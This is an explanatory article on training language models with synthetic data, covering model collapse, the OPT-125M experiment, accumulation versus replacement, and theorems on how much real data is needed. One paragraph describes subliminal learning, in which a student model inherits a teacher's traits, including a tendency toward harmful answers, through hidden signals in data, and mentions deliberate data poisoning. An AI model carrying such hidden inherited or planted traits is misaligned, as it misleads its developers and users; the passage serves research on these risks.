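# Safeguards for training language models on synthetic data: human data, verification, provenance and teacher choice

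## What synthetic-data pipelines are and what can go wrong in them

In language model training, synthetic data is text that one model wrote, rewrote or labeled and that another model then trains on. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. For years, people wrote nearly all of this text, and developers collected most of it by crawling the web. The supply of new web text has since leveled off, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a standard component of training. For Nemotron-CC, one corpus the paper cites, models rephrased two trillion tokens.

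Training on model output can also damage the next model. It may lose rare knowledge, or copy its predecessor's mistakes or habits. Which of these happens depends a good deal on how the developer makes the synthetic data and what other data they add.

### From seed text to the next crawl

A pipeline usually starts from existing text, which engineers call seed data. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a company that builds coding models, describes one such pipeline. Its seeds are web pages, code and technical documents. Engineers attach metadata to each seed, such as the voice or structure the new text should have. A generator, meaning one language model or a chain of them, receives the seed and metadata in a prompt and writes a new text. Filters then drop malformed or poor outputs. In the longer pipelines, a validator also scores intermediate drafts, and drafts below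 a threshold don't reach the next generator.

Synthetic text kept from a pool of about 4.4 trillion generated tokens made up about 13% of the training mix for Laguna XS.2, the smaller of Poolside's two models. Most of the pool came from the simplest design, a single rewriting call per document. Chains of several generators added on the order of a hundred billion tokens, and conversions such as mathematics into code added about ten billion. Poolside describes a tension between grounding (faithfulness to the seed) and entropy (variety in the output). It also warns that a task the generator cannot solve in one attempt produces biased data, so its engineers split up such tasks or strengthen the generator.

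The prompts can be simple. One that Niklaus and colleagues used begins "Rewrite the document as a clear, step-by-step tutorial"; others ask for a table, a list of questions and answers, or a mathematical word problem. To compare them, the researchers trained models of 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original web text. Leaving out the original half lowered the average benchmark score for all four formats, from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials but only from 15.31 to 15.20 for math problems. Most of the loss was in tests of everyday language understanding. Their finished dataset, FinePhrase, holds 486 billion tokens. A generator of only 1.7 billion parameters wrote it in about 14,700 hours of processor time, so synthetic text at this scale no longer requires a large laboratory. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese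 pipeline with the same sequence of prompts, seeds, generators and filters, which uses 15 seed datasets to cover subjects where good web text is scarce.

After mixing the data, developers train the model and release it. People then use the model to write articles, code and comments, some of which they publish, and the next web crawl collects that text along with other text on the web. A generation is one round of training a model, sampling from it and training the next model on the samples.

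Synthetic text therefore reaches a training set in two ways. Developers add some of it on purpose. This includes rewritten documents, worked solutions to mathematical or programming problems, and instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers for fine-tuning. Developers know which model wrote this text and what prompt and source it used. Poolside's system can trace a token in its training files back to the original document.

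The rest enters training data by accident, in text collected from the web. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone assembling a web corpus who sees only the text, with no labels, no record of how it was produced and no access to the model that produced it. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put his company's output at about 100 billion words a day, a figure that Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) cite in *Position*. Much of that stays in private chats, but the text that does reach the web hasn't been through any filter chosen by the developer who later collects it. A developer who wants to limit it has to identify it first.

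### Distributions, tails and test error

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible text. Human writing follows a distribution that nobody can inspect directly, and a language model is an approximation of it learned from samples. The tails of the distribution are its rare cases, such as text in a minority dialect, about an uncommon disease, or about a programming library with a few hundred users.

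Test error measures how badly a model predicts real text that its developers held back from training. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish the average error over all real data, called population risk, from the average over rare cases alone, called tail risk. Tail risk can rise sharply while population risk barely changes. If rare cases make up 1% of a corpus and the error on them doubles from 4 to 8, while the error on everything else stays at 3, the overall average rises only from 3.01 to 3.05.

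The usual measure of test error for language models is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if 34 tokens were equally likely.

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper models or to move an ability from one model to another. Most deliberate training on synthetic data is distillation in this broad sense, since the student trains on a teacher's outputs.

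### Three kinds of failure

Model collapse is degradation that builds up over generations of training on model output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, divide it into an early phase, in which the model loses the tails of the distribution, and a late phase, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. They trace it to three sources of error: a finite sample can miss rare cases; a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, as a single bell curve cannot fit two peaks; and the training procedure introduces its own biases. Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand carries some fact, and the next model trains on 1,000 sentences from a predecessor that learned the distribution perfectly. The chance that none of them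 carries the fact is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If the developer has discarded the earlier data, the fact cannot be recovered, so losses accumulate. In this simplified example, after enough generations the model always ends up repeating a single output.

A student model can learn errors as facts in a single generation, because it trains on a fluent false sentence exactly as it would on a true one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) estimates that 1.81% of the real documents contained a factual error, compared with 15.09% of the unfiltered synthetic documents at the smaller of two scales and 8.65% at the larger, where the generator had more real text to draw on. (About a third of each set made no claim that could be judged true or false.) *It's All Training* (2026) attributes such errors to missing grounding. Some generation methods can introduce claims that the source document never contained,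 which the student then learns. Clean data would not eliminate errors, since *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that standard training objectives lead to some errors even on an error-free corpus, but errors in the corpus can be expected to raise the rate. Mistakes may also become harder to notice over several generations. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline in which factual accuracy falls while the prose stays fluent.

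Inherited traits are harder to guard against by reading the data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a student model can acquire a teacher's trait, such as a fondness for owls or a tendency toward harmful answers, from data as bare as lists of numbers, provided that the two models share a base model or have closely matched ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes this from collapse on several grounds, including that the trait may be harmless, so the student need not get worse at anything, and that a single round of distillation is enough. Neither collapse nor subliminal learning requires an attacker, unlike data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants harmful training examples. Cloud and colleagues point out that an attacker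 could still exploit subliminal learning.

### The OPT-125M experiment

The experiment that made model collapse widely known appeared in *Nature* in July 2024. Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. An error-free model would have reproduced wikitext2. They trained the next model on the artificial text, had it generate its own, and continued this way for nine generations. They ran each version five times with different random seeds.

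They write the general form of the loop as a mixture,

p(next) = α·p(model) + β·p(previous) + γ·p(original),

where the three weights add up to 1 and give the shares of data from the newest model, from the previous generation's data and from the original source. Their theory covers the case in which α is 1, so that each generation discards everything earlier. This is replacement. (Accumulation, the alternative, keeps the original data and all earlier synthetic data as new data arrive.) The first of the two experimental settings also kept no original data and trained for five epochs, or passes through the dataset. The second trained for ten epochs and put a random 10% of the original examples back in at every generation.

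Shumailov and colleagues report that models trained with no original data lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity. This must mean that perplexity rose by that much from 34, not that it ended at 20 to 28, because the vertical axis of their graph runs from 35 to 60. With 10% of the original data, the damage was minor, and the axis runs only from 32 to 42. Even with no original data, the later models predicted Wikipedia text far better than the untuned model, so they had still learned part of the task.

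The researchers scored the generated text with the original model, which had been fine-tuned on real articles. A growing share of the text was highly probable under that model, but a small amount also appeared that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the original model continued with a muddled passage about Perpendicular Revival architecture, the fifth generation with a list of languages, and the ninth with jackrabbits whose tails were black, white, blue, red and yellow. Because this sort of repetition is common in generated text, the researchers tried penalizing it, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original.

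The experiment's design affects how these figures should be read. The team generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable continuations at each step and so favors common phrasing even before any retraining. They also fine-tuned a small model instead of pretraining new ones, because of the cost. It is disputed whether such a loop resembles the training of large commercial models.

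### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Did OPT-125M collapse? That depends on the definition, and Schaeffer and colleagues found eight of them when they went through 28 publications by hand.

Three definitions of collapse concern test error on real data. The loosest counts any increase over training on real data alone. Another requires a catastrophic increase, often without stating how large that is, and the third requires the error to grow without bound over generations. Other definitions concern the shape of the distribution: variety shrinks toward zero, the tails disappear, whole clusters vanish or blur together, or the model starts producing things with no counterpart in the real data. The last definition is a change in the scaling law, the rule by which error falls as training data grow. Under that definition, a model can have collapsed while still improving, if more data now help it less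 than they used to.

Schaeffer and colleagues apply these definitions to the OPT-125M curve in the 2023 preprint of Shumailov's work. Test perplexity first rose, then fell back, and settled 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. This is collapse if any increase counts, but not if the error has to grow without bound, because the curve flattened. Shumailov and colleagues called it collapse because later models produced text that the original model would never have written.

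The same thing happened with an image generator, StyleGAN2, whose error score doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment reported a collapse, but another team read the same graph as evidence that collapse had not occurred, because they defined collapse as error that grows without limit.

Even a mathematical proof can mix the measures. Shumailov and colleagues proved that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to samples from the previous curve, its width shrinks to zero and its expected distance from the original grows without bound. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the curve's center drifts a little at each refitting, not because the width shrinks. A remedy that preserved the width would therefore not by itself hold the center in place.

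Later experiments have used other measures of collapse. *SIGMA* (2026) ran up to 50 generations, again with 64-token blocks, used a fixed encoder to convert each generated text into a vector, and tracked how widely the vectors were spread. The spread shrank mildly but steadily, even though every generation restarted from the same base model. A perplexity curve might not show this, so a claim that a safeguard prevents collapse means little unless the measure is specified.

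The table below places each safeguard at the stage of the pipeline where it acts.

| Safeguard | Stage | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping earlier human data | Mixing | Collapse over generations |
| Setting a minimum share of real data | Mixing | Collapse over generations |
| External verifiers, such as unit tests and proof checkers | Filtering | Errors learned as facts; collapse |
| Reward models (which predict human ratings) and language-model judges | Filtering | Errors and low-quality text |
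| Varied seeds, prompts and generators | Seed collection and generation | Loss of tails and variety |
| Detecting and removing AI text | Crawling | Collapse through accidental synthetic text |
| Watermarks (hidden statistical signals) and provenance records | Generation, release and crawling | Accidental synthetic text; traits of unknown origin |
| Archives of human writing and new contributions | Seed collection and mixing | Loss of tails |
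| A teacher with a different base model | Choice of generator | Inherited traits |
| Human correction | Filtering and training | Errors learned as facts; collapse |

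## Keeping the old human data: accumulation against replacement

In the OPT-125M experiment, keeping a tenth of the original articles prevented most of the damage. A developer can also keep all the original data, along with everything generated since. This takes more storage and training time, but the developer doesn't need a way to tell human text from generated text.

### The two procedures

Replacement and accumulation follow the same loop of training, sampling and retraining. Under replacement, each new model trains only on the newest synthetic set. Under accumulation, it trains on a pool of the real data and every synthetic set so far. Each synthetic set is usually as large as the original data, so by the tenth generation the pool is ten times its original size and 10% of it is real. This basic version adds no new human text, so the real fraction keeps falling toward zero.

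Most early studies of model collapse used replacement. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that accumulation is closer to how the web grows and compared the two in a proof and in experiments.

### Why old data limit the error

The proof concerns linear regression, which predicts a label from d input numbers by giving each a weight and adding up the results. The real labels follow some true set of weights, w*, plus random noise of variance σ². A first model fitted to m data points then has an average squared error, beyond the unavoidable noise, of

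σ²d / (m − d − 1).

We call this amount one unit. With 10 inputs, a noise variance of 1 and 111 data points, a unit is 10/100, or 0.1. In each later generation, the latest model relabels the same inputs, with new noise of the same variance added to the labels.

Let w(n) be the weights of the nth model, and let ε(n) be the error that the noise in batch n would cause in a model trained on that batch alone. These errors are independent of one another, and each has an average squared size of one unit. Under replacement,

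w(n) = w(n−1) + ε(n).

The first model differs from the truth by ε(1), the second by ε(1) + ε(2), and so on. The errors are independent, so their squared sizes add up on average, and the nth model has an average squared error of n units. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this.

Under accumulation the calculation changes in one place. Because every batch has the same inputs, fitting the whole pool gives the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first n−1 batches average to w(n−1), and the newest batch alone would give w(n−1) + ε(n). Therefore

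w(n) = (n−1)/n · w(n−1) + 1/n · [w(n−1) + ε(n)] = w(n−1) + ε(n)/n.

The new noise in generation n has a weight of 1/n, which becomes 1/n² when squared. The total error after n generations is therefore 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² units. This sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow.

Accumulation also gives each model more data, but this does not explain the whole benefit. Suppose that at generation n the developer discards all old data but has the latest model label n times as many points, so that the training set is as large as it would be under accumulation. That generation then adds 1/n of a unit of error, and the total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, still grows without limit, though slowly.

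| Training data for each new model | Error at generation 2 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic set only (replacement) | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Newest synthetic set only, enlarged to match the pool | 1.5 | 2.93 | 5.19 | none |
| All real and synthetic data (accumulation) | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

Most of the damage under accumulation comes early. Of the 0.64 units that synthetic data eventually add, 0.55 have arrived by the tenth generation.

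Enough synthetic data can substitute for the old data. If the nth synthetic set were n² times as large as the original, replacement would have the same bound as accumulation, but the tenth model would need 100 times the original amount of data instead of ten times. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds no extra benefit from accumulation when the number of samples grows every round. It favors ordinary retraining in that case because the stored pool takes up increasing memory. *Context Collapse* (2026) extends the regression result to fresh inputs at every round, and from average behavior to individual runs. It shows that, with probability one, the error diverges under replacement and does not diverge under accumulation.

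All this depends on errors being independent from one generation to the next. If each model instead had the same bias b, accumulation would add b/n at generation n, and the total would again grow without limit. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) describe a case that fits this pattern in kernel density estimation, which models a dataset by drawing a small bump around each point and adding up the bumps. Sampling from the result always blurs the data a little. In the simplest version, the test loss can diverge very slowly under accumulation unless the researcher sets the width of the bumps carefully. Models may also have biases of this sort if they can't represent the true distribution, or if developers sample from them in a way that favors common phrases.

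### Experiments with text, molecules and faces

For their main experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained small language models: a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama-2 models with 12, 42 and 125 million. The original data were TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. The researchers trained each model for one pass over its training set, then used it to generate a new dataset as large as TinyStories for the next model. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which follows the model's own probabilities, and at 0.3, which strongly favors the most likely tokens.

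The table gives the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories. The last column is a control for dataset size, with fully synthetic data enlarged to match the accumulated pool.

| Model | First model | Fourth, accumulation | Fourth, replacement | Fourth, enlarged replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not run |
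| GPT-2, 9M, a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Llama-2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama-2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama-2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

The order matches the theory in every row. Enlarging the synthetic set helped, but the loss still rose. By the tenth generation of replacement, the GPT-2 model's loss had reached 2.91 at temperature 1 and 9.85 at temperature 0.3. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 18 and 19,000, up from about 6.

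Loss fell under accumulation, but this isn't good evidence that the models learned anything about the real stories from the synthetic ones. The fourth model was trained for one pass over a pool four times as large as the first model's, so it also had four times as much training. On a fifth of the stories, three passes over the original text alone gave a loss of 1.99, compared with 2.28 for one pass over the same text plus three synthetic sets. Extra training on the original data seems to have helped more than training on added synthetic data.

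GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were already synthetic. The experiment still tests whether a chain of models stays close to its source, but this source has a small vocabulary and simple plots, so it contains few rare cases for the models to lose. The table of losses under accumulation also stops at the fourth generation, which is too soon to reveal a slow drift.

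Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison beyond language models. They trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, on 40,000 examples for eight generations. Its test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation, but under replacement it jumped at the first synthetic generation and rose little after that.

The results for images were less favorable. The researchers trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and rebuild it, on photographs of celebrities. Under replacement, the models ended up generating a single face. Under accumulation, they kept producing varied faces, but test error still rose with each generation, though much more slowly than under replacement. Glasses and other accessories also stopped appearing in the generated faces, although the model could still represent them, since it could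 rebuild a photograph of someone wearing glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier image experiment, by Gonzalo Martínez and colleagues, in which quality fell fast even with accumulation. In that experiment, each generation seems to have added twice as much synthetic data as the whole pool already held.

Kazdan and colleagues then fine-tuned larger language models, Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset of instructions and responses. Test loss on the real examples rose under replacement and stayed stable under accumulation at all three sizes. They found the same contrast when they repeatedly fitted bell curves and kernel density estimates, two of the settings in which Shumailov and colleagues had first demonstrated collapse.

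### How far the guarantee extends

Linear regression is much simpler than a language model, and in the proof above the model only labels inputs supplied to it. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, show that the same bound holds for exponential families, a broad class of statistical models that includes logistic regression. They express the bound as efficiency, the share of the real data that would give an equally accurate model without synthetic data. Under accumulation, efficiency never falls below 6/π², or about 61%, so a model that starts from 1,000 real examples is always at least as good as one fitted to about 600 real examples alone. Under replacement, efficiency at generation n is 1/n, so by the tenth generation the model is only as good as one fitted to 100 real examples.

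Dey and Donoho point out that the top layer of a language model, which turns internal features into token probabilities, is a form of logistic regression. But their theorem takes the features as given, while a real network learns them from the same data. They also hold the number of generations fixed and let the dataset grow without limit. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, object that this keeps the fraction of real data constant, so the theorem can't show how much models degrade as that fraction shrinks.

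Barzilai and Shamir prove a result that covers the shrinking fraction, for models trained by maximum likelihood (choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, which is also the aim of pretraining). Their conditions are roughly these. The true distribution must be one that the model can represent. All parameter settings must allow the same set of possible outputs. Probabilities must change smoothly as the parameters change, and the data must carry some information about every parameter. If these hold, then except with a small probability δ, the error in the parameters is at most

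C · √(log(4d/δ) / m),

where d is the number of parameters, m is the number of samples added per generation and C is a constant. The number of generations doesn't appear in the formula. It affects only the smallest m for which the theorem holds, and only through logarithms. With 1,000 parameters and a δ of 5%, going from 10 generations to 1,000 raises this minimum about tenfold.

Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. The information condition looks doubtful for large networks, where many different parameter settings compute the same function. The guarantee also holds for only a finite number of generations for any given m, as Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*.

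The conditions can't simply be dropped. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of models that learns well from real data but collapses at the second model, even with all the original data in the training set. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The first model fits it almost perfectly, but assigns a tiny probability, on the order of 1/m, to numbers between 2 and 3, where m is the number of samples it generates for the next model. There is about one chance in five that at least one of these samples falls in that range, no matter how large m is. The family also contains distributions with a very tall, narrow spike, and placing the spike exactly on the stray sample makes the training data far more probable than any sensible fit does. The second model therefore fits the spike and ends up far from the true distribution.

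That family has to be tailored to the sample size. A second construction works for every sample size m, and the number of generations before collapse can grow arbitrarily slowly with m, for instance as log log m. Barzilai and Shamir call both examples artificial and doubt that similar ones exist unless a slight change in the parameters can transform the output. The examples still refute the claim that keeping the original data is always enough.

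### Accumulation on a fixed training budget

Full accumulation takes more compute with each generation, since the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a third procedure, in which the developer keeps all the data but trains each model on a fixed-size random sample of it. They compared this with replacement and full accumulation in five settings: bell curves, kernel density estimation, linear regression, instruction fine-tuning and pretraining on TinyStories.

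In all five, the test loss was between the losses under replacement and full accumulation. It usually leveled off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation. The paper's 2025 conference version describes this as "slow and gradual rather than explosive degradation".

The reason is that when the size of the training set is fixed, each successive model is trained on fewer of the stored real examples. Full accumulation trains every model on all 12,500 original HelpSteer2 examples. If each training set were limited to 12,500 examples, the tenth model would be trained on about 1,250 of the originals and the hundredth on about 125.

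Dey and Donoho simulated a million runs of 100 generations and could not tell whether the error was converging or still rising very slowly. In the simplest case, where each model is the average of a large sample, the arithmetic used above for regression suggests that the error converges. The error of the pool's average settles near 1.9 units, and the randomness of each draw adds about 1 more, for a total just under 3.

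### What a bounded average can hide

In these papers, accumulation "avoids collapse" in the sense that average error stays bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues state that collapse in their theory means error growing to infinity. The loosest definition that Schaeffer and colleagues collected counts any increase in error over training on real data alone as collapse. By that definition, linear regression with accumulation has already collapsed at the second generation, when its error is 25% higher.

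Without fresh real data, the lost accuracy does not return. For repeatedly fitted bell curves, Turgeman and Tirer prove that the expected squared error of the estimated center never falls from one generation to the next and never exceeds twice its starting value. Their example starts with 20 real points and adds 10 synthetic ones at each of 100,000 generations, and the error ends 74% above its starting value. This is more than the 64% in the regression result, which assumes that every batch is as large as the first.

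The curve also stays too narrow. Kazdan and colleagues prove that with m samples per generation, its expected variance settles at a fraction

sin(π/√m) / (π/√m)

of the true value. This is 84% for 10 samples, 98.4% for 100 and 99.8% for 1,000. With a large dataset the loss is negligible, and under replacement the variance would shrink to zero. But variance is a measure of overall spread, and says little about any particular rare case.

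In the earlier example, one sentence in 1,000 states a particular fact, each generation has 1,000 sentences, and models reproduce frequencies perfectly. Under replacement, the fact has about an 84% chance of vanishing for good within ten rounds of sampling. Under accumulation, it can't vanish from the pool because the original sentence is still there, but it can become much rarer. The first synthetic set has a 37% chance of omitting it, which would halve its frequency to one in 2,000. There is about a 5% chance that all ten sets omit it, which would leave one sentence in 11,000. A real model may fail to learn something that rare even though it is in the training data. In that case, if the next model trained on only 1,000 sentences sampled from the pool, it would have a one in eleven chance of seeing the sentence. The average test loss would not change noticeably in any of these cases.

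The missing glasses in the generated faces may be a loss of this kind. Another can occur before the final model is trained, if an earlier step limits which variables the model can use. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies variable screening, in which a statistician with thousands of candidate variables, such as the activity of 4,088 genes, keeps only those most strongly related to the outcome. When earlier models supply the outcome labels, the ranking can drift until screening drops a variable that matters, and later fitting cannot recover it. Accumulation prevents this only if the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the pooled data. If correlations among the variables have reversed that order, a larger pool does not correct it.

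## How much real data is enough

Keeping the original data can stop the error from growing, but only fresh real data can reduce it. Theoretical estimates of how much real data a training loop needs vary widely. One result in *Physical Review Letters* is that a single real data point per round can prevent collapse. Another theorem requires more than eight real samples for every synthetic one, even in the simplest case. The two results are compatible because they concern different models, define success differently and measure distance in different ways.

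### One real data point per round

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, the same broad class of simple statistical models that Dey and Donoho used. The simplest example is a coin, whose only parameter is its probability of heads. Suppose each model generates 100 flips, and the next model is fitted to them by maximum likelihood, which sets its probability of heads to the share of heads in the batch. If 53 flips are heads, the next batch will also contain 53 heads on average. Nothing pulls the probability back to its original value, so it drifts at random until some batch is all heads or all tails, after which it can never change. A coin that starts at 70% heads has a 70% chance of ending at all heads.

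If every batch also includes one flip of the real coin, all heads is no longer permanent, because the real coin eventually lands tails. With 100 synthetic flips per batch, the real flip also closes about 1% of the gap between the model and the truth in each round, on average. One real flip is still enough with a million synthetic flips. The pull toward the truth is then about 10,000 times weaker, but the variance of the random drift shrinks in the same proportion, so neither dominates in the long run. The real flip has to be new in every round, and adding one only at the start would not help.

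"Preventing collapse" here means that the model never gets stuck, which is much weaker than being accurate. Jangjoo and colleagues derive how often the model visits each parameter value θ in the long run. With m real points per round and no other safeguard, the frequency is proportional to

exp(−2m · D(q, θ)),

where q is the real distribution and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model predicts it. For a fair coin with one real flip per round, this formula makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. (θ is the log-odds of heads, so this takes a conversion.) The model is then wrong by 25 percentage points on average. With 50 real flips per round the typical error falls to about 5 points, and with 5,000 to half a point. In large batches, accuracy depends on the number of real flips per round and hardly at all on their share.

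The results are worse for rare events. If the real coin lands heads once in 1,000 flips and each very large batch includes one real flip, then under the formula the model's probability of heads is below one in a million about 97% of the time.

A prior, which is an assumption about the parameters that the developer builds into the fitting procedure, can also prevent collapse. Regularization, a common part of training, works in the same way. But a prior pulls the model toward the assumption, whether or not it is correct. Without outside data, the model's long-run behavior depends only on the prior, not on the original data. Some priors also fail to prevent collapse. Jangjoo and colleagues show that a Poisson model, which describes counts, still ends up predicting zero forever with an exponential prior unless it receives some outside data.

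King's College London's press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), states that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". In the 2025 preprint, Jangjoo and colleagues make the weaker claim that one point "may be sufficient", and say the effect depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data. Neither source shows that one document per round would prevent collapse in a language model. A coin has only one parameter, so every flip carries information about it, but a document about church towers carries almost no information about rare diseases. Jangjoo and colleagues also caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes. According to King's College London, the team found similar behavior in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and hopes to test larger ones.

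### A steady share of new real data

A theorem about accuracy needs a different setup, which Wang, Niu and Li (2026) define in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* and call contaminated recursive training. It resembles the growth of the web. Each round adds a fixed number of new real samples and a fixed number of synthetic samples from the latest model. As under accumulation, the next model trains on all samples so far, without labels showing which are real. The real-data fraction α is the fraction of each round's new samples that are real.

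The theorem also uses a number p, which describes how fast the same kind of model learns from clean data. If its error with n real samples is at most a constant times n^(−p), then after t contaminated rounds the error is at most a constant times

t^(−min(p, α)),

with an extra factor of log t when p and α are equal. As long as α is larger than p, contamination doesn't slow the guaranteed rate at all. Below that point, α sets the rate.

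To see where α comes from, suppose a model copies the pool perfectly. Its error is at most (1 − α) times the average error of all earlier models, because only the synthetic part of the pool contains errors. If errors fall as t^(−a), that average is about 1/(1 − a) times the latest error. The two factors cancel when a = α. Later models improve more slowly because synthetic data from early, poor models stay in the pool.

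Suppose p is 0.5, a common rate in statistics. If at least half of the new data are real, halving the error bound takes 4 times as many rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. If only a tenth are real, it takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many. The theorem gives an upper bound, so a real system may improve faster. But in simulations with 50 new real samples per round over 2,000 rounds, Wang and colleagues observed rates broadly in line with the theory, including the slowdown at low α.

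The bound applies when nobody can separate the real data from the synthetic data. A developer who could discard all the synthetic samples would recover the rate p, whatever α is. The theorem also assumes the real data is unbiased. If the new human text always has the same bias, the models converge to the biased distribution. If the bias fades over time, the rate at which it fades becomes a third possible bottleneck.

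The proof requires a convex distance between distributions and a uniform learning rate, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly cover training by likelihood or cross-entropy, the standard objectives for language models. They therefore tested a language model, fine-tuning a pretrained GPT model with 125 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for 50 rounds. Each round used 1,024 blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 0%, 10% or 100% of the blocks were real.

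With no real text, the variety of word sequences in the output fell almost to zero and test perplexity steadily worsened. With 10% real text, the output stayed varied and perplexity kept improving through all 50 rounds. That run used only about 5 million real tokens. But the model carried its parameters from round to round instead of retraining on a stored pool, and it had learned from real text before the experiment. None of the three settings trained on the real 10% alone, so it is unclear whether the synthetic text helped or merely did little harm.

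### A sufficient ratio that is far from necessary

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, set out to find the minimum ratio of human to synthetic data. Their model chooses among n possible outcomes, and θ is its list of probabilities. As data accumulate, the list follows

dθ/dt = [τ(θ) − θ] + μ(θ₀ − θ) + ε,

where θ₀ is the human distribution, μ is the number of human samples per synthetic one, and ε is training error. The function τ describes the effect of sampling temperature. The first term pulls the model toward its own output, and the second pulls it toward human data.

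With no training error, the theorem guarantees convergence if μ is greater than

2 / (T · δ · θ_min),

where T is the temperature, δ is the smallest probability in the human distribution, and θ_min is the smallest probability at the point where the model settles. For two equally likely outcomes at temperature 1, both probabilities are 0.5, so the threshold is 2/0.25, or 8. For 1,000 equally likely outcomes it is 2 million human samples per synthetic one.

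Yet at temperature 1 the model samples from its own probabilities unchanged, so τ(θ) equals θ and the first term vanishes. Only the pull toward human data remains, and the model converges to θ₀ for any μ above zero and any number of outcomes. The ratio in the theorem is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The proof bounds the pull of synthetic data separately, at its maximum strength, so it does not account for the cancellation.

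At lower temperatures, this equation does give a minimum ratio of human to synthetic data. With two equally likely outcomes and a temperature of 0.5, the model exaggerates whichever outcome is slightly ahead. Solving the equation shows that it needs more than one human sample per synthetic one to stay balanced, whereas the theorem requires more than 16. With one human sample for every four synthetic ones, the model settles at about 89% for one outcome and 11% for the other. This distortion is lasting but not a total collapse, and developers could avoid it by sampling at temperature 1.

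Marchi and colleagues correct a weakness in an earlier guarantee, which used ordinary Euclidean distance. Two distributions over 10,000 outcomes, one spread evenly over the first half and the other over the second, have no outcomes in common, but the Euclidean distance between them is only 0.02. A guarantee of staying within 0.02 of the truth would therefore be almost worthless. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher–Rao distance, which is π/2 for these two distributions, the largest value it can take. Under this stricter measure, their proof requires a human-to-synthetic ratio that grows faster than n^2.5 to keep the error on the order of 1/n, but it doesn't show that a model trained with less human data would fail.

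### Why 1% synthetic data can count as collapse

The most pessimistic result concerns a single training run. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, return to linear regression, with d inputs, n examples and label noise of variance σ². A share s of the labels is synthetic and comes from a slightly wrong rule, whose average squared distance from the true rule is c². When n is much larger than d, the test error is about

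σ²d/n + s²c².

The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not. The fitted model is roughly an average of the true rule and the wrong one, and more data in the same proportions only estimates that average more precisely. Any fixed share of synthetic data, even 1%, therefore stops the error from falling below some floor, which is collapse in the sense of a changed scaling law.

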